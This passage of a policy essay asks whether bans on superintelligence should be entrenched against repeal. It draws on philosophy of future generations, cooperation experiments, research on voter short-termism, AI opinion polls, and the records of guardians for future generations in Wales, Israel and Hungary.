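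If he is right, extinction would harm the living even if it came after their deaths, because it would defeat projects they care about. Hilary Greaves, reviewing a later book of his, calls these "reasons of interest" and lists three other kinds of reasons he gives for caring about future generations, based on love, valuation and reciprocity. None of the four requires that people who never exist have a complaint. They also fill a gap in the present-interest argument, which gives little weight to what happens after everyone now alive has died. For example, a cancer researcher today has reason to care about a catastrophe in 2150 if it would make her work pointless.

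Scheffler's evidence is a thought experiment and a novel. He admits that his claims about our reactions are conjectures, and he doesn't say that everyone shares the attitudes he describes. In his first lecture he sets aside people who believe in a traditional afterlife, who make up a large part of most electorates. It is also unclear how long humanity must survive for our projects to be worthwhile. A cure for cancer would surely be worth finding even if people could use it for only five hundred years, so concern for our projects may not require humanity to survive for millions of years.

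Scheffler's argument supports safety rules better than it supports entrenching them. If the living already care deeply about humanity's survival, they have a reason to vote for rules that protect it. Entrenchment would help if they cared but were inattentive, or if a temporary majority was willing to risk extinction. It wouldn't be a way of respecting their values if, after reflection, most of them came to value something else more.

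Finneron-Burns goes further in limiting the objection to the living. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She judges these reasons by contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can reject a principle only because of what it would do to someone, and a person who never exists has no standpoint from which to object. Therefore, only the last two reasons count.

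That is enough to condemn an AI system that kills everyone, and to justify strict rules against building one. It gives a much weaker objection to a peaceful extinction, in which people come to prefer AI companions and gradually stop having children. If everyone chose this freely, the main objection would be the distress of the last generations, which might be severe if Scheffler is right about how much we depend on having successors. Many readers will feel that something has gone wrong even if the last people die content, but they need Frick's claim about the value of humanity, or something like it, to explain why.

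### The people who exist and cannot vote

About 2.4 billion of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people are under 18. Almost none of them can vote, though a few countries, including Austria and Brazil, let 16-year-olds do so. González-Ricoy's article counts children among future generations, while his review with Rey treats them separately. The distinction matters here because neither puzzle applies to children. An eight-year-old already exists, and no decision about AI can change who she is. If a repeal leads to her death at 20, it deprives her of most of the life she would otherwise have had. If it leads to permanent rule by a few before she is old enough to vote, she will never be able to.

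The comparison with a trustee is almost literal for children, because the inheritance already belongs to people who can later ask what happened to it. Many children born in 2026 will still be alive in 2100, so a catastrophe at any time this century would happen to people who are already alive. Someone who expects the main danger within a few decades can therefore base nearly all of the case for safety rules on people now living. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey reply to a similar argument about climate change that very long-term effects may still require representatives of the unborn. For AI, their reply matters most if the danger comes slowly or late.

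Children's deaths already count in the cost-benefit calculations, which include the whole population and not just voters. But children can't vote, which is a further reason not to leave the decision entirely to a majority of adults. Parents give children some protection, since most would vote against a serious risk to their own families. But not all adults have children, and old or sick voters have more reason than children to accept risk.

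In the example based on Nick Bostrom's formula, using a child's interests instead of an average person's lengthened the best delay before launching superintelligence by only about four years, while putting humanity's survival first lengthened it by about 28. Most of the extra delay therefore depends on valuing the existence of future people, which representing children's interests does not fully capture.

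Children's lack of a vote is also temporary. If a country entrenches an AI ban in 2030, the youngest children then alive will be able to vote by 2048, a year before Jefferson's 19 years would run out. Until then, entrenchment protects them from a decision they have no part in, but afterwards it can stop them from making the decision themselves. Rose objects that newcomers take decades to outnumber the people who were alive when a law was passed. But every age group is a minority, and a 25-year-old who is outvoted has still taken part in the decision.

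A more direct remedy would be to give children votes. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986 that parents cast them on their children's behalf. Whatever its other problems, this would give young people's interests more weight without fixing any policy in advance.

Children in 2048 won't be able to vote either, so supporters of a permanent rule could argue that some people will always need protection from a majority they can't join. That is a good reason for each generation of adults to think hard before lifting a ban, and perhaps to entrench it for another 18 years. But it is a weaker reason for the adults of 2030 to decide for every later generation, because the adults of 2048 will be able to see the children they are putting at risk and will know much more about AI.

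## Whether voters neglect the future and AI risk

Letting each new generation of adults decide whether to keep an AI ban is dangerous only if a majority would choose badly. Supporters of entrenchment usually expect bad choices because of short-termism, the tendency of voters and politicians to favour near benefits over larger distant ones. The German judges gave short-termism as one reason their constitution limits what parliament may decide about nature. But voters may be less short-sighted than the politicians they elect, and the case for entrenchment depends a good deal on which group is responsible for the short-termism.

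### Voting on what to leave for the next group

Researchers can study how people treat future generations with a game in which later players stand in for people who don't exist yet. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues put players in groups of five and gave the first group a pool of 100 units. Each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group, but if it took more, every later group got nothing. Each group had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. Players gained nothing by taking less, because the people who benefited came later and couldn't return the favour.

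In 20 games without regulation, 68 per cent of players took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but this wasn't enough to preserve most of the pools. Eighteen of the games continued to a second group, and the first group had left something in only 4 of them. No fourth group received a full pool.

In another 20 games, the players voted on how much each of them should take, and everyone received the median, the middle of the five votes. All 20 pools survived to the end of the game. Suppose three players want to take 10 units each and two want 20. If they choose separately, they take 70 units and destroy the pool. If they vote, the median is 10, so they take 50 units and the pool refills. Voting also raised the share of players who asked for 10 units or fewer, to 88 per cent. Hauser and colleagues think that many people will sacrifice for the future once they know that nobody else in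 the group can take advantage of it.

Voting failed when it bound only part of the group. In a third version, three players had to follow the median of their own votes while the other two took whatever they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' choices to simulate 10,000 pools for each version. After 15 generations, 84 per cent of pools had survived when the vote bound everyone, but only 1.5 per cent when it bound three of the five players.

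The two unbound players resemble AI companies that a national law can't reach, and making the law harder to repeal does nothing to restrain those companies. The game poses another problem for supporters of entrenchment, because each group protected people it would never meet even though it voted afresh, by simple majority, and could not bind the next group.

For *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) ran a similar game with 415 participants. The pool refilled if a group took 40 units or fewer, but some groups knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50. The uncertain limit is closer to the position with AI, where nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it. Groups that voted preserved the pool 88 per cent of the time when they knew the limit and 85 per cent when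 they didn't. Groups that didn't vote preserved it 17 and 23 per cent of the time, respectively.

This result favors majorities, but the evidence is limited. Hauser worked on both studies, so the second isn't a fully independent replication. The stakes were small, since players could win a bonus of at most $1. Players also knew that there was a limit and what would happen if they crossed it, whereas many voters doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe.

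Groups were also less likely to preserve the pool when each player had to give up more to do so. When Hauser and colleagues lowered the limit by 10 units, the chance that a group would preserve the pool fell by about 15 percentage points. AI might offer voters cures and much higher incomes, which are far more tempting than a dollar.

Finally, the players decided for themselves. Balmford and colleagues cite other research in which groups cooperated less when elected representatives decided for them.

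### Why prevention wins few votes

Election results reflect less well on voters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied federal disaster spending and presidential elections in 3,141 American counties from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time, adjusting for national swings and disaster damage. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but there was no detectable gain from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning.

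Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. But from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of only $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on disaster relief.

An AI safety rule is an extreme form of preparedness. If it works, voters can't see the catastrophe it prevented. Healy and Malhotra give this as one possible reason for their result. A government may therefore get no credit for keeping a necessary AI ban, but if it lifts the ban, it can point to new medicines and jobs, at least until something goes wrong.

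Voting records don't show what voters want. In 2021, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, asked 2,932 American adults whether the government should put spending on disaster prevention or disaster relief first. Sixty-nine per cent chose prevention and 20 per cent chose relief. Most people who distrusted the government also chose prevention, and it stayed well ahead after respondents had read arguments for both sides. A second survey in 2023, after the pandemic had faded from the news, also found strong support for prevention.

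Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballot measures, where people may choose less wisely than they do in surveys, and found that voters passed measures on disaster prevention as often as other measures. They suspect that voters like prevention but rarely hear about it, whereas relief follows a disaster that is already in the news. Politicians may mistake voters' silence about prevention for a lack of interest. Research described in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* found that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster.

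These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's. Voters can want prevention and still fail to reward it with their votes, and a politician who hopes to win the next election will respond to what voters reward. If that is the problem, publicity is a more natural remedy than entrenchment. For example, a requirement to publish the long-term risks of every bill would make those risks easier for voters to notice.

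### Impatience or distrust

Voters who ignore the future because they don't care about it are a greater danger to later generations than voters who doubt that the government will keep its promises. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, tried to distinguish between these two motives. They asked Americans about a plan to raise taxes and cut benefits slightly now to avoid much larger tax rises and cuts when the Social Security pension system ran short of money. Each person read that the shortage was 5, 10 or 40 years away, with the number chosen at random.

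*Does Timing Matter?*, a 2008 draft of the study, gives results for the first 1,067 respondents. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for the plan was 0.10 lower when the shortage was 40 years away than when it was 5 years away. The effect was moderate, about as large as the difference associated with having a college degree.

The effect of delay also seemed to depend on trust. In one comparison, delay made no detectable difference to people who trusted the government not to waste taxes, but among those who trusted it least, delay reduced willingness to pay for the plan by 18 points out of 100. The draft's evidence on trust is fragile, because the pattern was clear for only one of three questions about trust, and only when respondents were asked what they would pay. In the published article, which also uses a second wave of interviews, Jacobs and Matthews conclude that much of the discounting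 comes from uncertainty about whether policies will work and whether politicians will stick to them. They found little evidence of impatience.

Even pensions paid forty years from now will go to people already alive. In *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, Barnfield (2024) tested whether people care less about benefits that arrive after their own deaths. He asked 2,405 people in Britain to choose between pairs of imaginary life-saving policies that differed in cost, number of lives saved and delay. People were 8 percentage points less likely to choose a policy if its benefits came shortly after their deaths rather than during their lives, and 14 points less likely if they came long afterwards.

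Survey respondents steadily preferred saving lives sooner rather than later, but their concern showed no special drop at the end of their own lives. The number of lives mattered more to them than the date, and they preferred saving many lives later to saving a few soon. *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?* (Christensen and Rapeli, 2021) found only a slight preference for more immediate rewards in Finland. Generosity was easy in these surveys because the budgets were imaginary and nobody had to give up a treatment they needed.

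If distrust is a large part of the problem, supporters of entrenchment can make their case without insulting voters. People may refuse to give up the benefits of advanced AI for the sake of people living in 2090 because they expect some government to lift the ban in 2035 and waste the sacrifice. An entrenched ban would be a more credible promise. Jacobs and Matthews (2017) similarly argue in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* that support for costly public investments depends on the institutions that are supposed to deliver the benefits. On this view, a majority might want entrenchment as a way to secure the benefits it is making sacrifices for. But people who distrust politicians may also distrust the judges and officials who would enforce the ban.

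### Speaking for people who are not there

The Japanese future design experiments suggest that people's concern for later generations depends partly on how they discuss a decision. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, by Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues, describes one in which groups of three students made choices that affected later groups. In some groups, one student had to represent future people. Of these groups, 60 per cent chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent of the others.

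The deputy had no veto and had to persuade the other two members of the group, so the result supports milder proposals for representing future people, such as advisory panels, better than it supports an entrenched rule. It is also weak evidence against the complaint that advice is useless. However, students discussing small payments for an hour are in a very different position from a parliament under pressure from investors, and 40 per cent of the groups with a deputy still chose to take more for themselves.

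### Democracies compared with autocracies

Comparisons between countries give little support to the idea that voters are the main obstacle to protecting future generations. Jamie McQuilkin's Intergenerational Solidarity Index scores countries on ten indicators, including forest loss, child mortality and national saving. The philosopher Roman Krznaric reports in *The Good Ancestor* that 21 of the 25 highest-scoring countries were democracies and 21 of the 25 lowest were autocracies.

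Wealth probably explains part of the difference. Rich countries are more often democracies, and low child mortality reflects good hospitals as much as concern for future generations. In a narrower comparison of 128 countries, Hauser and colleagues found that the more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies, even after allowing for income, inequality, literacy and corruption. That is still only a correlation, and neither comparison covers dangerous technology.

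The scores bear on Porter and Gibbons's suggestion that societies should be free to experiment with alternatives to democracy, since the main alternative now in use seems to do worse. They are much weaker evidence about entrenchment, because most of the democracies have entrenched constitutions, and their good scores can't show whether an unrestrained majority would have done as well.

### What people tell pollsters about AI

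Polls suggest that most people want more caution on AI than they are getting. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two priorities for the government. Eighty per cent wanted it to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while nine per cent wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight per cent said not far enough, and 21 per cent said too far.

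Campaigners have asked about more drastic measures. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent wanted developers to build it as fast as possible. In January 2025 YouGov polled British adults for ControlAI. Sixty per cent favoured banning AI that is smarter than humans, and 87 per cent wanted developers to have to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them.

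The results all point the same way, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried about stolen passwords would count as a supporter of safety rules. A requirement to wait for proof of safety sounds reasonable to almost anyone who hasn't heard that the proof might take fifty years. Gallup did mention slower development, but none of these questions specified the losses it could cause, such as lower economic growth or patients dying while they wait for a cure. In the Social Security study, support was lower when people were asked what they would pay.

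Public support for strict AI rules may also have little effect on elections. Few Americans named AI as the country's most important problem in 2025, and a voter who favours strict rules may still choose a candidate who opposes them if that voter cares more about inflation or immigration. It is unclear from the polls whether people are thinking of later generations or of themselves. If they mostly fear for their own lives and jobs, their answers support the present-interest argument.

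### What governments did

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium from the bill. The margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed.

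Blackburn wanted to protect state laws on children's safety online and on the imitation of musicians' voices, and many state officials of both parties objected to losing their powers. Extinction wasn't the main issue, so the senators' vote not to stop the states from regulating AI doesn't show that they would support a ban on superintelligence.

The White House continued to press for fewer state AI rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the draft federal bill of June 2026 had a similar aim. In September Trump was still promising to encourage AI rather than restrain it. Other governments have also been less cautious than poll respondents. The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, and Britain declined to support a ban on superintelligence.

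California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to prepare safety plans and be able to shut their systems down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed the milder SB 53 a year later.

Leading the Future, a political fund that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, supports candidates who favour lighter AI regulation. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

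In 2025 and 2026, the danger to AI safety rules came mostly from officials and firms who ignored the majority, not from the majority itself. But some officials supported such rules. Senators stopped the moratorium, and legislators in three states passed safety laws. Voters also bear some responsibility. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and the party won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Probably very few people based their vote on that promise. But politicians have little reason to respect a majority opinion that never affects how people vote, as Healy and Malhotra found with disaster preparedness.

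### Whom an entrenched rule would have to restrain

This weakens the argument for protecting future people from voters, but one could still argue that voters need protection from their own representatives. A rule meant to guard against voters should require more than a majority of them to repeal it, whereas a rule meant to guard against officials should require only the voters' consent, given by a simple majority in a referendum. Under the second kind of rule, a government that had promised investors it would lift an AI ban would first have to persuade the public. Leading the Future could spend money on that campaign too, but it would have to do so openly.

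A two-thirds rule in the legislature is less suitable. It would make it harder for officials to lift a popular ban, but it could equally protect a rule that officials and firms had written to benefit themselves. If Congress had passed the ten-year moratorium and entrenched it this way, the states would have been unable to enforce their safety laws, and just over a third of either house could have blocked repeal even if most Americans wanted it.

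Most of the recent disputes also weren't about repeal. Newsom's veto stopped a bill before it became law, so a ban on repeal wouldn't have helped. Such a ban can't make a reluctant government enforce a law either. Where the public wants stricter rules than its representatives will adopt, letting citizens force a vote on a new law might do more good than any protection for existing ones. Several American states, including California, already allow this.

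The better argument for entrenchment is that a generally careful majority may still fail occasionally, and one failure is enough to cause an irreversible catastrophe. If every group that voted had a 12.5 per cent chance of failing, as in the game run by Balmford and colleagues, only about 26 per cent of pools would survive ten groups in a row. If a group instead had to vote twice to destroy the pool, and the two votes were independent, each group's chance of failure would fall to 1.6 per cent and about 85 per cent of pools would survive.

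Real votes on an AI ban wouldn't be independent, because the same investors and the same rivalry with other countries would probably influence both votes. The gain would be smaller than in this example, perhaps much smaller. But a second vote after an election would still catch some of the mistakes that a majority makes in a panic or a rush, without letting a minority overrule a majority that still wants repeal after time to think.

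## What happened when states appointed guardians for future generations

Since the early 1990s, several democracies have appointed officials to speak for future generations. Governments created these offices with pollution, pensions and public spending in mind, not AI, and much of the offices' work has concerned the environment. They are still the best evidence of how elected politicians treat a guardian for future people when that guardian obstructs their plans.

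### Wales and the duty to explain

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies to meet present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. It set seven goals, including a prosperous, a healthier and a more equal Wales, and created a Future Generations Commissioner, whom Welsh ministers appoint for seven years. Derek Walker took up the post in March 2023, so his term was due to last well beyond the May 2026 election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament.

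The commissioner can advise public bodies, review how they plan for the long term and recommend changes. After a review, a body must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations, unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to deal with the problem, and it must publish its response. *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?* (Rose, 2024) classes duties of this kind as "hard power" because the body can't ignore the guardian. But a council that publishes a well-argued refusal has complied with the Act. The commissioner cannot block a bill, overturn a decision or fine anyone.

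Supporters of the Act often point to Welsh First Minister Mark Drakeford's decision in June 2019 to cancel a relief road for the M4 motorway near Newport. The road would have cost well over £1 billion and crossed a protected wetland. Sophie Howe, the commissioner at the time, had argued against it at the public inquiry, although the planning inspector recommended building it. Drakeford cited both the cost and the environmental damage, so he might have cancelled the road even if she hadn't objected.

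The Act did much less for campaigners trying to save a secondary school in the Afan valley around the same time. They argued that the council had neglected its duties to future generations. The judge thought those duties were too general and aspirational for a court to enforce in such a case, and the school closed. In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales concluded that the Act was not driving the change its designers had intended across public services. In his own five-yearly report that year, Walker urged public bodies to protect their spending on prevention, which they evidently still found easy to cut after ten years with a guardian.

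None of the seven goals is about catastrophic technology. Human extinction would defeat all of them, but the commissioner's office has 28 staff and covers issues from public transport to the Welsh language, so it will mostly encounter AI as a question of skills, public services and fairness. A commissioner could choose to raise the risk of losing control of AI, but the Act doesn't contain the explicit duty to consider existential risks from technology that Jones and colleagues recommend. Most decisions about frontier AI are also beyond the powers of the Welsh public bodies that the commissioner oversees.

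### Israel's commissioner and the empty post

In 2001 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commissioner for Future Generations. According to a Knesset document quoted in Rose's survey of proxies, it did so because politicians sometimes solve a problem for their present voters and hope that the consequences will be "the problem of another government or another Knesset". The commissioner could examine any bill and appear before the committee responsible for it. The document's examples of possible harm include pollution, damage to pension funds, genetic engineering and "the consequences of a technological development", so an office with the same remit today could take up AI.

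The first commissioner, a former judge named Shlomo Shoham, had only four employees, but his position in the legislative process made up for that. Of the eight guardians that Rose compares, only his office had access to the stage at which parliament adopts a law. Even a request for time to study a bill could inconvenience a coalition that wanted to pass it quickly.

When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset didn't appoint a successor, even though the office had become more popular with the public since its creation. Rose attributes this to disputes over the budget and over the commissioner's strong influence on parliamentary work. Politicians didn't need to repeal the law at first, and it stayed in force for several years with nobody in the post.

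### Hungary's ombudsman becomes a deputy

Hungary's office grew out of a campaign by the environmental group Védegylet, which in 2000 put forward a draft bill by László Sólyom, the first president of the country's Constitutional Court. The parties showed little interest, so the campaigners set up an unofficial ombudsman, which took up cases and published annual reports as an official one would. Debisso and Szabó (2021), in *An Institution for a Sustainable Future*, recount that two attempts to pass the bill failed before parliament approved it almost unanimously in 2007. By then Sólyom was president of the republic and had used his position to support the bill. Sándor Fülöp became the first official ombudsman in May 2008, after a two-thirds vote.

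He was also the last to hold the post in that form. Hungary's new constitution, the Fundamental Law, came into force in January 2012 and merged the country's separate ombudsmen into one office under a Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. The guardian of future generations became one of the Commissioner's two deputies.

| | Ombudsman, 2008–2011 | Deputy commissioner, since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Independent office with 34 staff | Part of the Commissioner's office |
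| Remit | Mainly the right to a healthy environment | All interests of future generations |
| Investigations | Could open his own | Can propose and join them, but the Commissioner conducts them |
| Access to the Constitutional Court | Direct | Only by asking the Commissioner to apply |
| Rose's score for formal power, out of 21 | 19 | 13 |

The deputy has a wider remit than the ombudsman had but much less power to act on it. Debisso and Szabó think the new arrangement works well. If the Commissioner refuses to open an investigation that the deputy wants, the Commissioner must report the refusal and the reasons for it in the annual report to parliament. Debisso and Szabó write that no Commissioner had ever refused. Szabó is a former deputy, so he isn't a neutral judge of the office.

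A later deputy, Gyula Bándi, has had less success. His *Recent development/climate litigation* describes how parliament turned emergency decrees on mining, forestry and nature conservation into ordinary law, to the benefit of business. He twice suggested that the Commissioner challenge this legislation in the Constitutional Court, but neither suggestion had succeeded by the spring of 2026. Because the deputy depends on the Commissioner's cooperation, the arrangement can work for years and then stop working without any change in the law.

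### Article P and the forests

The constitution that demoted the ombudsman also declares, in Article P, that natural resources, biodiversity and cultural artefacts are the common heritage of the nation, and it obliges the state and everyone else "to preserve them for future generations". Katalin Sulyok, then chief legal adviser in the deputy's office, explains in *The Public Trust Doctrine, the Non-Derogation Principle* (2021) that this makes the state a trustee, which must manage the country's natural wealth for people who come later. The duties that the Constitutional Court has derived from the article include the conservation of options, which Szabó wants such offices to concentrate on.

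The best test of Article P was a dispute about logging. Private forest managers had lobbied several times for looser rules, and each time the government had dropped the idea after objections from environmental groups and the deputy. In 2017 parliament amended the Forest Act despite the same objections. Until then, the authorities could restrict logging around a protected bird's nest as widely and for as long as they thought necessary. The amendment limited the protected zone to 50 metres, and anything stricter needed the landowner's agreement. It also opened some protected forests to commercial logging.

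ClientEarth's *Forests and Nature Protection in Hungary* reports that environmental groups complained to the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, who asked the Constitutional Court to review the amendment. The deputy joined him in making the case. In June 2020 the court agreed with all but one of their objections and struck down the provisions concerned.

The judges applied the principle of non-derogation, which they had used since 1994. Under this principle, Parliament may reduce the existing legal protection of the environment only if this is necessary to serve a competing right or constitutional aim, and proportionate to it. The judges found that the amendment had made protection less effective on every point. They accepted that landowners' property rights could be a legitimate reason for this, but held that the amendment gave those rights far too much weight. An owner who profits from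 felling trees is unlikely to agree to fell fewer. The one change they allowed gave priority to flood protection and military needs in some forests.

The deputy's public statements had failed to stop the amendment, but the entrenched clause succeeded. Enforcing the clause, however, required someone to bring a case. According to *Main decisions of the Hungarian Constitutional Court*, the government, a quarter of the members of parliament, the president of the supreme court, the prosecutor general or the Commissioner can request a review of a law in force, but the deputy can't. If the Commissioner at the time had been as unhelpful as Bándi later found his own, Article P might not have protected the forests.

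One advantage of non-derogation for AI safety rules is that nobody has to know in advance which rule is best. A majority that wanted to weaken a rule would have to justify doing so in court, as under the German climate ruling. An obvious justification would be patients' health, and the Hungarian constitution includes a right to health. Judges would then have to decide how large a risk of catastrophe a new treatment could justify, which is much harder than deciding how far loggers should stay from a nest.

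The forest case also took about three years from the amendment to the ruling, and ClientEarth notes that a constitutional review of this kind has no deadline. Three years would be far too long to wait after the repeal of a ban on superintelligence, so the court would need the power to suspend the repeal as soon as somebody challenged it.

### What the court could not make parliament do

In June 2025 Hungary's Constitutional Court annulled the emissions target in the country's climate law, with effect from 30 June 2026. The law required emissions to fall by at least 40 per cent between 1990 and 2030. By the government's own account, the country had already achieved this by 2023, so the law required no further cuts before 2030. The judges held that this was unfair to future generations.

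Parliament hadn't weakened the target, so non-derogation didn't apply. The judges relied instead on the principles of precaution and prevention, which they said require lawmakers to keep reviewing old laws as scientific knowledge develops. A law can therefore become unconstitutional only because nobody has updated it. This principle would be valuable for AI, because a safety threshold that was adequate in 2026 could be useless a few years later.

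The court also told parliament to pass fuller rules on climate change by the same date. In the spring of 2026 Bándi reported that the government had proposed nothing, and that nobody could force it to. If parliament did nothing, the ruling's only direct effect would be to remove a weak target without replacing it. Like Ekeli's power of delay, a clause such as Article P is better at protecting existing laws than at getting new ones passed.

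### A new two-thirds majority

Two-thirds of the members of parliament can amend the Fundamental Law. In April 2026 the party of Péter Magyar won that many seats, ending sixteen years of government by Viktor Orbán's Fidesz. On 13 July parliament amended the Fundamental Law by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz members stayed away, according to RTVE's *Hungría aprueba una reforma constitucional para destituir al presidente Sulyok* (2026). The amendment was designed to end the term of President Tamás Sulyok, who as a judge had been in charge of preparing the forest case. It also set a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which would remove the head of the court.

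The government presented the amendment as temporary until Hungary had an entirely new constitution, and planned to start consulting the public in the autumn. Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* reports that the amendment also reduces the number of laws that only a two-thirds majority can change. It mainly targeted officials from the Orbán years rather than environmental protection, but whoever drafts the new constitution will have to decide whether to keep Article P and the deputy.

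Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) criticised the government for giving the public five days to comment, and compared the plan to Fidesz's removal of senior judges in 2011. Magyar replied that voters had given him a mandate to dismantle Orbán's system. He may well be right that the courts and the presidency needed reform, but two rival parties have now rewritten the constitution without needing each other's votes. Hungary's electoral system gives extra seats to the winner, and in 2014 Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats with about 45 per cent of the vote. If repealing an AI ban took a two-thirds vote, the ban would be hard to repeal in a country where no party ever wins that many seats, but in Hungary it might last only until the next landslide.

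### Eight guardians compared

Rose compares eight independent guardians, all created by countries that were liberal democracies at the time. He scores each guardian out of 21, with one point for each feature it has, such as the power to recommend policies, access to the courts or a basis in the constitution. He also classes a guardian as strong if it is based on an act of parliament and has at least one "hard power".

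| Guardian | Years | Score | Class | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, ombudsman | 2008–2011 | 19 | Strong | Replaced by a deputy commissioner |
| Israel, Knesset commissioner | 2001–2006 | 15 | Strong | Post left unfilled |
| Hungary, deputy commissioner | Since 2012 | 13 | Weak | Active |
| Wales, commissioner | Since 2016 | 12 | Strong | Active |
| Canada, environment commissioner | Since 1996 | Under 12 | Weak | Active |
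| Malta, guardian | Since 2012 | Under 12 | Weak | Active |
| United Kingdom, Sustainable Development Commission | 2000–2011 | Under 12 | Weak | Abolished |
| France, council for future generations | 1993–1995 | 6 | Weak | Posts left unfilled |

All four guardians that disappeared did so close to a change of government. In Britain, a new government closed the Sustainable Development Commission, which had 60 staff, citing the need to cut spending. The French council's president, the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, resigned in protest at nuclear weapons tests, and the government never filled the posts again. Governments can also weaken a surviving office by underfunding it. Malta's first guardians stepped down because they had so little money, though the government responded with a larger budget.

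A legal basis gave these bodies only limited protection. The British and French bodies had no act of parliament establishing them and did not survive, but Israel's commissioner had one and did not survive either. Hungary's ombudsman had a basis in the constitution as well as in statute, but a governing party with two-thirds of the seats could replace the constitution.

### The bootstrap objection and its inversion

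Some philosophers expected that strong guardians would never exist. In 2015, Michael Kates raised the "bootstrap objection" that a short-sighted democracy won't create an institution that could correct its short-sightedness, any more than a man can lift himself by his own bootstraps. Karsten Jensen similarly argued that year that if voters and politicians cared enough about future people to appoint a powerful guardian, they would hardly need one.

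Rose tested this objection by looking at conditions in the three countries that created strong guardians. If the objection is right, strong guardians should appear only where it was easiest for politicians to think ahead, for example when the economy was growing and unemployment was low. Wales fits this pattern. But Hungary and Israel created the two most powerful guardians when growth was below average, unemployment was above average and the political system was hard to reform. In Israel, a single member of parliament started the effort.

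The objection still has some force as a claim about what usually happens. Rose searched 84 countries and territories that Freedom House rated as free and found only three strong guardians. Nobody has counted the proposals that failed. Kates also seems to overlook that politicians can be far-sighted at one moment and short-sighted at another. The Knesset members who created the commissioner recognised their own habits and described them in writing, but five years later they found his interference intolerable.

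This suggests the opposite problem, which Rose calls the inverted bootstrap objection. Democracies can create strong guardians but won't keep them, because sooner or later the guardian will use its powers against somebody who can abolish it. Israel closely fits this pattern, which is half of the dilemma that Jones and colleagues described.

Hungary is a less clear example than it first appears. Rose cites reports that politicians disbanded the office of the ombudsman, Fülöp, because of conflicts over his independence. But the same reform also merged the other specialised ombudsmen into the new office, so some of them would have lost their independence even without those conflicts. The weak British and French bodies don't fit the objection either, since they had few powers that could have threatened a government.

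Eight cases are also too few to show that strength puts a guardian at risk. Two of the three strong guardians disappeared, compared with two of the five weak ones, a pattern that seems to support the inverted objection. But if strength made no difference and the four that disappeared were a random selection from the eight, they would include at least two strong guardians half the time, in 35 of the 70 possible combinations.

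Rose concludes that guardians of medium strength last longest, provided that they neither depend completely on politicians nor ignore them. This is plausible, but Malta's guardian still exists and the British commission doesn't, even though they have the same score. The score also covers only formal powers and gives every feature equal weight, so the right to publish advice counts as much as the power to delay a decision. Rose says that he didn't measure what the guardians achieved, and a guardian might survive for decades because politicians have no reason to notice it.

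### Many clauses and few offices

Constitutional promises to future generations are much more common than offices to represent them. In *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (2021), Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler found that 81 of 196 constitutions, or about 41 per cent, mention future generations. Only a handful of countries have ever had an independent guardian. Making a promise has no immediate cost to a government, whereas a commissioner must be paid and can speak to the press.

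The count doesn't show how many of these promises have any effect, which depends largely on judges. Hungary's Article P became a limit on parliament because the Constitutional Court treated it as a binding rule from 2015 onwards. Other courts might read the same words as a statement of good intentions, which is how the Welsh judge read the 2015 Act. Drafters of a constitutional clause on AI would have to make it precise enough for a court to enforce, and even then they couldn't be sure that a court would enforce it.

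### An AI guardian with the power to block repeal

None of the eight guardians had a power like that of the imagined commissioner, whose consent a legislature would need to lift an AI ban. Rose lists only powers that at least one real office has held, and the closest is a suspensive veto, which can delay a decision but not prevent it. No surviving guardian has even that power. Shoham annoyed the Knesset by interfering with ordinary bills, so a guardian who kept a country out of a technology worth trillions of dollars would surely face much greater hostility.

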